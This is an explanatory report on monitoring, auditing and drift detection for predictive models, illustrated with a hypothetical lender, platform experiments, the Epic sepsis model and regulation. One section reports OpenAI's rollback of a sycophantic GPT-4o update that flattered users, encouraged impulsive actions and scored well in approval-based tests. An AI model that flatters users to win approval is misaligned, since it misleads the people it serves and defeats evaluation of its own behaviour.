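### Long experiments on online platforms

Online platforms have the most experience with this kind of validation, because they run thousands of randomised experiments. Most of these last a few weeks, but the companies care about effects over months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of 26 experts, most of them from 15 platforms. The experts largely agreed that effects seldom change direction over time. In a review of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision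 after two months 95% of the time.

Two months may be too short to see the worst cases. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. In another Facebook experiment, sending only the most relevant notifications reduced the time people spent on the site at first but increased it after a year. *PinEqualizer* (2026) reports a similar pattern at Pinterest. Showing users new content had short-term drawbacks, but comparison with a long-running hold-out group that didn't get it showed a larger gain in users who kept coming back.

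Such reversals were most common when companies changed the quality of content, raised prices or pushed harder for revenue. A lender's decisions about interest rates and debt collection seem more like these changes than a typical website redesign.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a short-term measure requires at least some long experiments. Even then, the measure is reliable only for changes similar to those tested. In their hypothetical example, a team learns from past experiments that people active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it will raise seven-day activity without raising 60-day activity. The available long experiments are also a biased selection, because companies stop obvious failures early.

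### Engagement and what people say they want

These experiments mostly test whether early behaviour predicts later behaviour. In a few studies, researchers have addressed a separate question by asking people directly whether they want what a platform shows them.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose, which favoured tweets likely to get a reaction, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one.

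The algorithm's tweets scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and its political tweets scored 0.18 lower than those in the other set. They were also angrier and more hostile to political opponents. Yet the algorithm clearly increased use of the site. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running experiment in which Twitter users without it saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets.

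The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study captured a single moment. Stated preferences also have faults. When the researchers rebuilt each feed from the tweets that people rated highest, hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) did not find this narrowing among young adults. The feeds they chose had about as much political variety as a feed ranked by engagement, although they differed from that feed more than a random ordering did.

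Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey in which Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. The answers showed that the company's earlier rules for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3%, the share of videos identified as matches that were correct.

### Further checks and what they catch

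A random survey is good at measuring problems that someone thought to ask about, and it is most informative about typical cases. Other checks cover some of what it misses.

**Guardrail metrics** are measures that must stay within limits while a team improves something else. Suppose the lender tests a new collection method on half its borrowers and will accept a rise in difficulty of at most two percentage points. With 400 borrowers in each half, the margin of error is about plus or minus four points, so the lender could find no significant rise even if the true rise exceeded two points. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point rise when the method is harmless, the lender needs about 2,800 borrowers in each half.

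Guardrail metrics work best when they measure a specific harm. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of that size takes about 6,300 people per group. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative comparison with others fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change measurably.

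A second proxy helps if it has different weaknesses from the first. The lender could track borrowers' new loans elsewhere, which appear on credit files even if it collects repayments on payday. If defaults fall while new borrowing rises, the lender would need to find out why. Likes and shares would be a poor pair because a sensational post can raise both.

**The highest-scoring cases** are worth checking by hand, because optimisation has the strongest effect there. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it was among the 1–2% that reached the most people. Checking only average posts would not have revealed this. Each month, someone at the lender could check the bank statements of the 50 highest-scoring applicants for misread income.

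**Comparing groups at equal scores** can reveal the kind of fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the hospital software, where equally scored patients were not equally ill. Among borrowers with a predicted default rate of 5%, the lender could compare rates of difficulty between those with stable incomes and those with variable incomes. A group that makes up a tenth of a 400-person survey has only 40 members, which gives a standard error of about six percentage points, so the lender should survey more people from such a group.

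**Bunching**, an excess of cases just past a threshold, is a sign that people are trying to meet the threshold. Suppose the lender requires an income of £20,000. Most nearby £100 bands contain about 100 applicants, but the band just below the minimum has 40 and the one just above has 160. Chance would rarely change a band's count by more than about 20. Salaries cluster at round numbers, so the lender should check whether the same pattern appears at £21,000, or appeared at £20,000 before the rule was introduced. If it appears only at the minimum and only since the rule, brokers may be inflating incomes, or they may be looking harder for genuine earnings when an applicant falls just short. The lender can distinguish the two by verifying the incomes just above the minimum.

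### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

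OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Automated tests before launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but did not identify sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable figures, and it launched because users had responded well.

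The user trial was a weak test for this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just been used as a reward in training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well in the trial.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

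Both accounts come from the company and neither includes test results, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs data contributed. Long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, since people may be satisfied for years with an adviser who tells them what they want to hear.

### When the monitor becomes a target

One objection to all these checks is that a measure used to judge a system becomes something to optimise. Experts consulted by Rao and colleagues named this problem, known as Goodhart's law, as a major difficulty for monitoring itself.

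Meta trained a model to predict answers to its survey about interests, then used the predictions to rank videos. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%, while engagement also rose. The change was probably an improvement, since the survey measures what viewers want better than watch time does. But the ratings are no longer independent evidence of improvement, because the system is now designed to raise them. Predicted answers can also be poor substitutes for real ones. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers.

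Luck can also make a check misleading, as it did with the broker who had the fewest defaults. Suppose the lender surveys 400 borrowers about each of 20 collection letters. If every letter satisfies half of borrowers, the highest satisfaction rate in the survey will still be almost 55% on average.

Fresh random samples solve this part of the problem. When the lender surveys new people about the winning letter, the score will drop back to around 50%. Random selection also makes a survey harder to manipulate from outside, because people can't volunteer for it as they can press a button or report a post. But new respondents don't help if the question itself is flawed. A lender that asks only about missed bills may end up with borrowers who pay every bill but skip meals. Rotating the questions helps with this, though each question then gets fewer answers. *What News Recommendation Research Did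 (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news service that rotates its survey questions, though it does so to keep surveys short.

An organisation can also hide some measures from the team that is optimising the system. The lender's credit team, for example, might know that somebody checks affordability but not how. There is little published evidence on how well this works, and a hidden measure becomes less effective with use. Each time it blocks a change, the team learns something about what it contains, and after enough attempts the team can find changes that pass without knowing why they pass. The team also cannot fix a problem that nobody will describe to it. One compromise is to tell the team about the harm and withhold only the exact questions and the choice of cases.

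Direct human review is the hardest check to optimise against, because a reviewer can notice things that nobody had listed. OpenAI's testers came closer to the truth than its figures did, although they missed the specific fault. The company overruled them, so review only helps if somebody has the authority to act on it. Reviewers' standards can also drift, which the lender can check by mixing a few old files with the new ones. Review is slow too, which limits the sample. If the lender can examine 50 borrowers' finances in depth each year, and 18% are in difficulty, it should expect to find about nine, and its estimate of the rate will have a standard error of more than five percentage points. That is far too imprecise to track the rate over time, but reading nine such files could be enough to discover that the trouble starts on payday.

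## What an audit adds to continuous monitoring

The lender's credit team chooses what to measure, sets the alarm thresholds and decides how to respond to alarms. Its dashboard shows the results of those choices, but not whether they were sound. Suppose the team gets three alarms in one spring because actual defaults exceed predictions by more than one percentage point. It dismisses the alarms as a nuisance and raises the tolerance to two points. The chart turns green again, and a manager who opens it in the autumn sees nothing wrong.

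The dashboard also cannot show that default within 12 months is the wrong thing to count, or that the team earns a bonus for keeping that number low. An auditor can look into all of this, because an audit covers the monitoring and the people who run it as well as the model. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, adds that when a product team examines its own system, "evaluation" is a better word than "audit".

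Audits are too infrequent to replace monitoring. If a fault is equally likely to begin on any day and an auditor comes once a year, the fault will last six months on average before anyone looks for it.

### Who carries out the audit

Auditors differ in what they can see, whom they answer to and whether they can force a change:

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|
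| Internal audit team | Code, logs, records and staff | Separate from the team that built the system, but on the same payroll | Depends on senior managers or the board |
| Outside firm under contract | Whatever the contract allows | The client usually sets the scope and may control publication | Depends on the client, or on conditions set by a funder |
| Researchers, journalists and campaign groups | Often only public documents and the system's outputs | Choose their own questions | Publicity or a lawsuit |
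| Regulators and courts | Can order access within their legal powers | Independent of the organisation | Orders, fines or a ban |

Outside researchers often have the most freedom to audit a system but the least access to it. Scheffler (2026), in *Opening AI's black box*, quotes the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, who describes AI audits as a way to understand a system without direct access to its internals. Most outside researchers work this way, but an internal auditor can read the code. Diakopoulos treats the ability to try inputs and observe outputs as the minimum access an audit needs. An auditor who also has the source code, model parameters and training data can check more.

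*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reviews audits in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, and its cases show how much an audit depends on access to the system. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links records belonging to the same person. It could not get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings. In Buenos Aires, campaign groups brought a legal challenge to a facial recognition system that the authorities could lawfully use only to find fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations showed searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the challenge ended with a ruling that the system was unconstitutional.

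An audit done under contract can give auditors access to data without making their findings public. In 2019 and 2020 Eticas, the organisation behind the review, audited a Latin American country's model for identifying children at risk. The institution that had funded the model prompted the audit, and the auditors got broad access to data. They delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

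### Procedures for internal audit and model validation

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a widely cited procedure for internal audits. It has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it might harm.
2. Mapping: they work out who built it, who is affected and how it could fail.
3. Collecting artefacts: they gather documents about the data, the model and the decisions its developers made.
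4. Testing: they try to make the system fail and judge how serious each failure would be.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the organisation's stated principles, and draw up a plan to fix or abandon the system.

Raji and colleagues designed their audit procedure for use during development, when a team can still abandon a system with little loss. They illustrate it with invented products, so their paper explains how to run an audit but doesn't test whether the procedure catches more faults than other methods. According to Diakopoulos, they see internal and external audits as complementary.

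Banks have been checking models already in use for longer, and they call this model validation. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three parts. A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model keeps working in use. The lender's dashboard covers the last two, but it would take a review of conceptual soundness to question why the model predicts default within 12 months.

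The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get things changed. A junior analyst who spots a fault but has no influence over the credit team does not qualify.

### An audit of the lender, step by step

Suppose the lender hires an outside auditor and gives her full access. The figures for the lender are again invented.

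The auditor starts by writing down her tests and what would count as failing them, before she sees any results. This makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials in which the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% to 8% after researchers had to register their trials in advance, though registration may not explain the whole fall.

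The auditor then compares the system's stated purpose with what it does. The board approved the model to support lending that borrowers can afford, but the technical specification covers only default within 12 months. According to the minutes, the team chose 12 months to fit its yearly retraining, and nobody proposed a longer period or a direct measure of affordability.

Next she checks whether she can reproduce past decisions. She draws 200 applications at random from the past year and runs the logged inputs through the model version and approval rule in force on each date. If all 200 decisions match, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the year's decisions would fail to match. Nine do not match, all from one week in March. The log lists the old model for that week, but the scores fit the new one, so somebody released the new model before its validation was complete.

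Scores can be impossible to rebuild when they depend on a supplier's model. If the company that reads bank statements for the lender has withdrawn last year's version of its model, the auditor cannot rerun it, but she can still compare the income estimates that the lender stored with the original statements.

The auditor recomputes performance from the payment ledger with her own code. The dashboard shows a default rate of 4.0%, or 2,400 of 60,000 loans, but she gets 4.6%. The difference is 360 loans that the lender rescheduled shortly before they became 90 days late. Rescheduling them may have been right, but the dashboard counts them as successes. She also tests the model on recent loans that the team has not used for training or for choosing the cut-off.

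An accurate figure can still mislead. The child-welfare model had an AUC of 0.94, but it predicted an event that happened to only about 3 in 1,000 children. At the threshold in use, it identified 73% of the children who experienced the event. If that threshold flagged the top 5% of scores, the model would flag 5,000 out of 100,000 children, including 219 of the 300 who would experience the event. It would miss the other 81, and more than 95% of the children it flagged would be false alarms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are right that AUC was the wrong figure to give caseworkers. They also say the rarity of the event inflated it, but strictly, AUC doesn't depend on how common an event is.

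The next step is to test whether the target is valid. Officials described the child-welfare score as a measure of a child's vulnerability, but it predicted entry into a protection programme that separated the child from their family. Of five candidate outcomes, the model could predict this one best, but it was not the closest to the harm officials wanted to prevent. Many abused or neglected children never enter such a programme, because it is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears about them. The model learned to treat those children as safe. The lender would make the same mistake if it tried several definitions of default and kept whichever gave the highest AUC. Its auditor therefore surveys borrowers herself and follows older loans to month 24.

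She also looks at the groups the system affects, including people missing from the data. The child-welfare model scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had left that age group out of both training and testing. They had also removed indigenous status from the inputs, but indigenous children still got higher predicted risks than other children, and the removal made this difference harder to monitor.

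An overall figure can hide large differences between groups. In 2021 Eticas published an audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating. Among flagged patients aged 18 to 39, the warning was correct for 67.9% of men but only 39.3% of women. The system also missed women of that age 1.43 times as often as its comparison group. The auditors had 2,874 records from one hospital, so some groups must have been small and the exact ratios are uncertain. Staff still had good reason to be careful with younger women's scores.

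Finally, the auditor traces what happened to the 12 alarms the lender's monitors raised in the past year. Staff fixed the cause of four and recorded why another three needed no action. They closed three without giving a reason, and the last two stopped only because the team increased the threshold. She recalculates those two with the old threshold and finds that both would still be active.

Months without an alarm also need checking, since the monitor may be broken. The auditor takes a copy of a normal week's data, puts monthly income in the annual income field, and runs the monitor on it. If the monitor raises no alarm, the lender can conclude very little from the quiet months.

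### Records that must exist beforehand

An auditor can interview staff and run surveys at any time, but cannot recover inputs that the lender has overwritten. The lender needs to start keeping these records when it launches the system:

| Record | What an auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose, chosen measure and rejected alternatives | Tell a deliberate choice from an accident |
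| Inputs as they stood on the day, with the score, decision and any change by staff | Rebuild a decision |
| Every version of the model and approval rule, with dates of use | Find out which version made a decision |
| Outcomes, with the date each became known | Separate what staff could have known from hindsight |
| Alarms, thresholds and who changed them | Trace the response to a warning |
| Complaints and incident reports | Find harms that nobody chose to measure |
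| Characteristics such as ethnicity, kept apart from the model's inputs | Compare results between groups |

Organisations may hesitate to hold sensitive records, such as those about ethnicity or health. The child-welfare auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets organisations that build or use AI systems process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

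Some records belong to suppliers. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that contracts for public-sector systems should guarantee access to documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing. A private lender needs the same terms and should ask for them before signing, while it can still choose another supplier.

### The outside check of Epic's sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model was in use at hundreds of US hospitals before outsiders had published much evidence about its accuracy. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. They found an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic, the model's maker, had reported.

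At the alert threshold they studied, the results for every 1,000 hospital stays were roughly as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight alerts were false. The alerts also gave doctors little new information, since only 7% of patients with sepsis both triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics.

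Timing explains at least part of the gap between the two sets of figures. When the researchers also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then, doctors may already have suspected sepsis and ordered tests or drugs, and the model's inputs included some of their actions. A hospital dashboard that used scores from the whole stay could have shown a good AUC for a model that gave little warning.

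Epic replied that the study had not accounted for the tuning hospitals do before they use the model. Tuning the alert threshold would change the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The study covered a single health system, so other hospitals might have had different results.

In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. These changes address faults that the researchers had described. The researchers could not order the changes, so publication probably helped bring them about, although the timing alone does not prove it.

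### How rare outside audits are

The Michigan researchers could check a commercial model because their own hospitals used it and they had the patients' records. Few outsiders have that access. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 outside audits and assessments of deployed systems published over the past decade in the regions they reviewed, and only 10 to 15 under the strictest definition. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published outside audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By contrast, they cite a 2024 British government study that identified 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK.

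Galdon Clavell and Magaard list four patterns that recur in their evaluations: invalid targets, performance claims that look worse once one considers how rare the event is, systems that score people unlike those in their training data, and bias that persists after developers remove characteristics such as ethnicity. All four appear in the child-welfare audit, which provides the most detailed evidence. They are plausible faults to look for in other systems, but there are too few cases to show how common they are.

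The review also draws largely on Eticas's own work. Its authors, one of whom is president of an auditors' association, want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants, which would create more business for auditors. Their interest does not make the count wrong, and the refusals of access and unpublished reports support their case. The evidence for their claim that audits are cheap is weaker, because they describe their budgets as modest without giving figures.

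Thirteen lighter assessments by Eticas in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region suggest that a full audit is not always necessary. Eticas found risks worth fixing in every system, and most of the systems were at an early stage, when changes were still easy to make. For a system that estimates coffee yields in Uganda, for example, Eticas advised balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data and anonymising farmers' records before releasing them. But teams that followed such advice got no certificate, easier funding or other reward.

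### Legal and supervisory duties in December 2026

Official rules on monitoring and model changes have moved a good deal in 2026, and many older summaries are out of date.

The standard reference on model risk for US banks used to be SR 11-7, guidance from April 2011. The Federal Reserve replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, described above. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

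The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Banks should also validate and monitor models they buy from suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, but in April the regulators said they planned to ask for information about how banks use both.

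Article 72 of the EU AI Act, in *Chapter IX*, sets post-market monitoring rules for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or sell them under their own name. Providers must collect and review experience of how their systems perform in use, so that they can identify any need for immediate correction. They must also write a monitoring plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation.

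The EU's July 2026 amendment changed the timetable:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for stand-alone uses such as employment and, as the National Law Review notes, credit assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in products that EU safety law already covers |
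| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The amendment postpones the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but it does not postpone Article 72. Because the duty in Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, it covers few systems in practice until that definition takes effect. Other systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If the hypothetical lender also operated in the EU, it would need to know whether its yearly retraining counts as such a change.

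The amendment also gives the EU's AI Office much stronger powers than most outside auditors have. These powers cover some systems, including AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The office can enter premises, order a company to explain its system and keep its data, and appoint independent auditors. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that do not cooperate.

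US medical device law addresses a different problem. Approval normally applies to a device as it was on one date. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must generally make another submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it changes a device in a way that requires review. Since 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission as long as the device remains safe and effective.

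The FDA's nonbinding *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. Such a plan also gives an auditor something specific to check, because the manufacturer has stated in advance what it will change and what tests each change must pass. The lender could write a similar plan for its yearly retraining.

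Monitoring the performance of medical AI after launch is less settled. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers for this, and in August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them.

None of these provisions requires an independent auditor to examine a system in use and publish the results.

### Can an audit certify a bad objective?

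Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit which begins after an organisation has chosen its objective can certify an unfair policy. They call this "bias laundering". A political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, auditors check the system against that target, and the public hears that the system has passed. The hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness could have passed a test of how accurately it predicted costs.

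New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, which compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. A tool that picked applicants at random would do well because it would select every group at about the same rate, but it would be useless for finding good employees. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that fewer than 5% of the employers covered published an audit, and that those that did reported acceptable results.

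Auditors can also examine the objective, as the child-welfare auditors did. Ragnedda and Ruiu want to improve audits rather than abandon them, and propose that every important audit should establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors and who can contest a decision. Organisations could add these questions to their existing reviews.

Diakopoulos defends audits more modestly, arguing that a good audit states what it did not examine. A narrow test of whether the lender calculates default correctly is still useful, provided nobody presents it as proof that the loans are affordable. This is hard to enforce, since a company can advertise that it passed and mention the audit's limits only in an appendix.

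Both replies work best when an organisation has a reasonable purpose and a poor measure of it. The lender's board said it wanted affordable lending, so the auditor can judge the 12-month default rate against that aim. If the board had said only that it wanted profit, a model that found borrowers who repay by skipping meals would have met its objective. The auditor would then need a standard from outside the company, such as the FCA's rules on affordability. Some choices have no such standard, such as whether a government should score children at all. An auditor can then describe the consequences and name who made the choice, but has no special authority to call the choice wrong.

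## Turning alarms into decisions before a failure becomes normal

The lender's auditor traced a year's alarms and found two that had stopped only because the credit team raised the threshold. The team was not trying to hide anything. An organisation can detect a failure and still come to accept it, usually through small steps that each seem reasonable.

### How a failure comes to be accepted

False alarms are a common first step toward treating failure as normal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the lender runs 40 checks a week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. It will get about 104 false alarms a year. If four real faults also raise one alarm each, an employee who dismisses every alarm will be right 96% of the time.

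*High-Reliability Health Care* reports that medical devices in hospitals can sound several hundred alarms per patient per day, and that perhaps 85% to 99% of them do not signal any danger. Staff respond by ignoring the alarms, turning them off or resetting them to unsafe levels. A voluntary US reporting programme recorded 98 alarm-related events between 2009 and June 2012.

Raising a threshold is sometimes right, because the original may have been too strict. But raising it without finding out which alarms were false is a mistake, and the mistake is hard to correct later if nobody wrote down the reason for the change. In their 2025 survey, Leest and colleagues report that engineers often set monitoring rules by personal judgement and record them only in chat messages or private notes.

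Staff also adapt to bad outputs. Suppose the income software underestimates what self-employed people earn, and experienced underwriters learn to add 25% to its figure. The cases they review come out about right, so complaints fall, but the error remains in every case they don't review. When those underwriters leave, new staff may not know about the correction.

*What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, an interview study in hospitals, describes a clinician who joined a hospital and found its process for obtaining blood for transfusion oddly loose. He said that after a while people just accept that this is how things work. Staff were often unsure whether to raise a problem that everyone else treated as normal. The lender could therefore ask new employees what surprises them. It could also count how often staff override the system.

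### Fixed and moving reference periods

A change can also escape notice because the lender keeps updating the data it uses for comparison. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which tests for drift in e-commerce data, compares new data with a fixed reference from before any drift and with a moving reference from the recent past, which changes as new data arrive. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) had already distinguished these two kinds of comparison.

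Suppose that 20% of applicants score between 7% and 9%, just inside the lender's approval limit, and that this share grows by 1.5 percentage points a month, reaching 38% after a year. The table shows the population stability index (PSI) for two groups, applicants inside the band and applicants outside it.

| Month | Share in the band | PSI against the previous month | PSI against the original month |
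|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 0.0014 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 24.5% | 0.0012 | 0.012 |
| 6 | 29% | 0.0011 | 0.044 |
| 9 | 33.5% | 0.0010 | 0.095 |
| 12 | 38% | 0.0010 | 0.161 |

In the monthly comparison, PSI stays near 0.001, about a hundredth of the level at which lenders usually investigate. PSI grows roughly with the square of the change, so a change 12 times as large raises it more than a hundredfold. All 12 monthly values add up to only 0.013.

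The fixed comparison works, but it does not pass 0.10 until month ten. A tolerance of two percentage points for any band would be much faster. The change in the share exceeds that tolerance in month two when measured from the original month, but never when measured from the previous month.

Detectors that monitor a model's errors over a short recent period have a similar weakness. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that small windows of data are good for catching sudden drift but might miss gradual change.

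Moving references are still useful for finding the date of a sudden change, and a fixed reference goes out of date. If the lender launches a product for a new kind of customer, every later month will differ from the fixed reference, and staff will start to ignore the alarm. It makes sense to run both comparisons and to replace the fixed reference only by a recorded decision, after somebody has shown that the system worked well in the new period. The lender should also keep the original data so that it can measure the total change since launch.

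Retraining can change the reference without anyone deciding to change it. If the credit team uses each new model's training data as its reference, the PSI of 0.16 falls to about zero on the day the new model goes live.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes trouble on earlier flights with the booster rockets' rubber seals, called O-rings. Engineers repeatedly made fixes, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Before the last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F. Their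 managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

Vaughan found from the records that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it, although she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules. In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she writes that engineers and managers together came to define the situation in a way that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed procedure might have found little to report.

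*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions that recur in cases of normalized deviance: pressure to produce, past success taken as proof of safety, divisions between departments that keep warnings from decision-makers, and overseers who grow too close to the people they oversee. At NASA, pressure also reversed the burden of proof. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 those urging caution had to show that it was unsafe.

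Past success is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the lender has ignored the same alarm 12 times without harm, the chance of harm each time could still be as high as 22% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

It is unclear how far the idea applies to automated decisions, but people have used it well beyond spaceflight. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* applies it to healthcare, and Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The full evidence, however, exists only after something has gone wrong. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases, which also include the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster.

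A team may also relax a rule because it has learned something. Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial test for AI companies' safety policies. Changes should follow new safety information if the companies are learning, and competitive pressure if deviance is becoming normal. The lender can apply this test to its thresholds by checking whether each increase came after an investigation or after a month of missed sales targets.

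Unlike NASA, the lender gets thousands of outcomes a year, so it can check whether the alarms it dismissed came before worse results. But its failures are spread over many borrowers who never meet, so there may be no single disaster that forces the company to investigate.

### Responding to an alarm

The response to an alarm should start with the data, because a fault in the records can look like a change in the world. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, use the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave and sees recorded listening fall. If people are listening less, more of them will leave, and the model may need retraining. If the software failed to match some users to their listening history and filled the gaps with zeros, the users haven't changed, and engineers need to repair the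 records.

The researchers simulated both problems and tried to estimate the model's performance without knowing who had left. One standard method assumes the population has changed, while another assumes the records have changed. The table shows each method's average error in estimating the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers the model identifies with the share of its warnings that are correct.

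| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming the population changed | Assuming the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

A wrong assumption about the cause gave a worse estimate than assuming that nothing had happened.

For the growing score band, the lender first **confirms the data**. Staff look for missing values and wrong units, check whether anyone released new software, and run stored bank statements through the supplier's income model again. They find no fault.

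Next they **locate the change** by splitting the applicants by product, region and broker. Six large brokers send 40% of applicants, and the share of those applicants in the band has risen from 20% to 65%. Among other applicants, it is still 20%. In real cases, the change is often harder to locate. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, difficulty in tracing a fault through connected components was the most commonly reported problem, appearing in 31 of 94 sources. None of the 94 monitored a whole system, from data preparation to the effect on the business.

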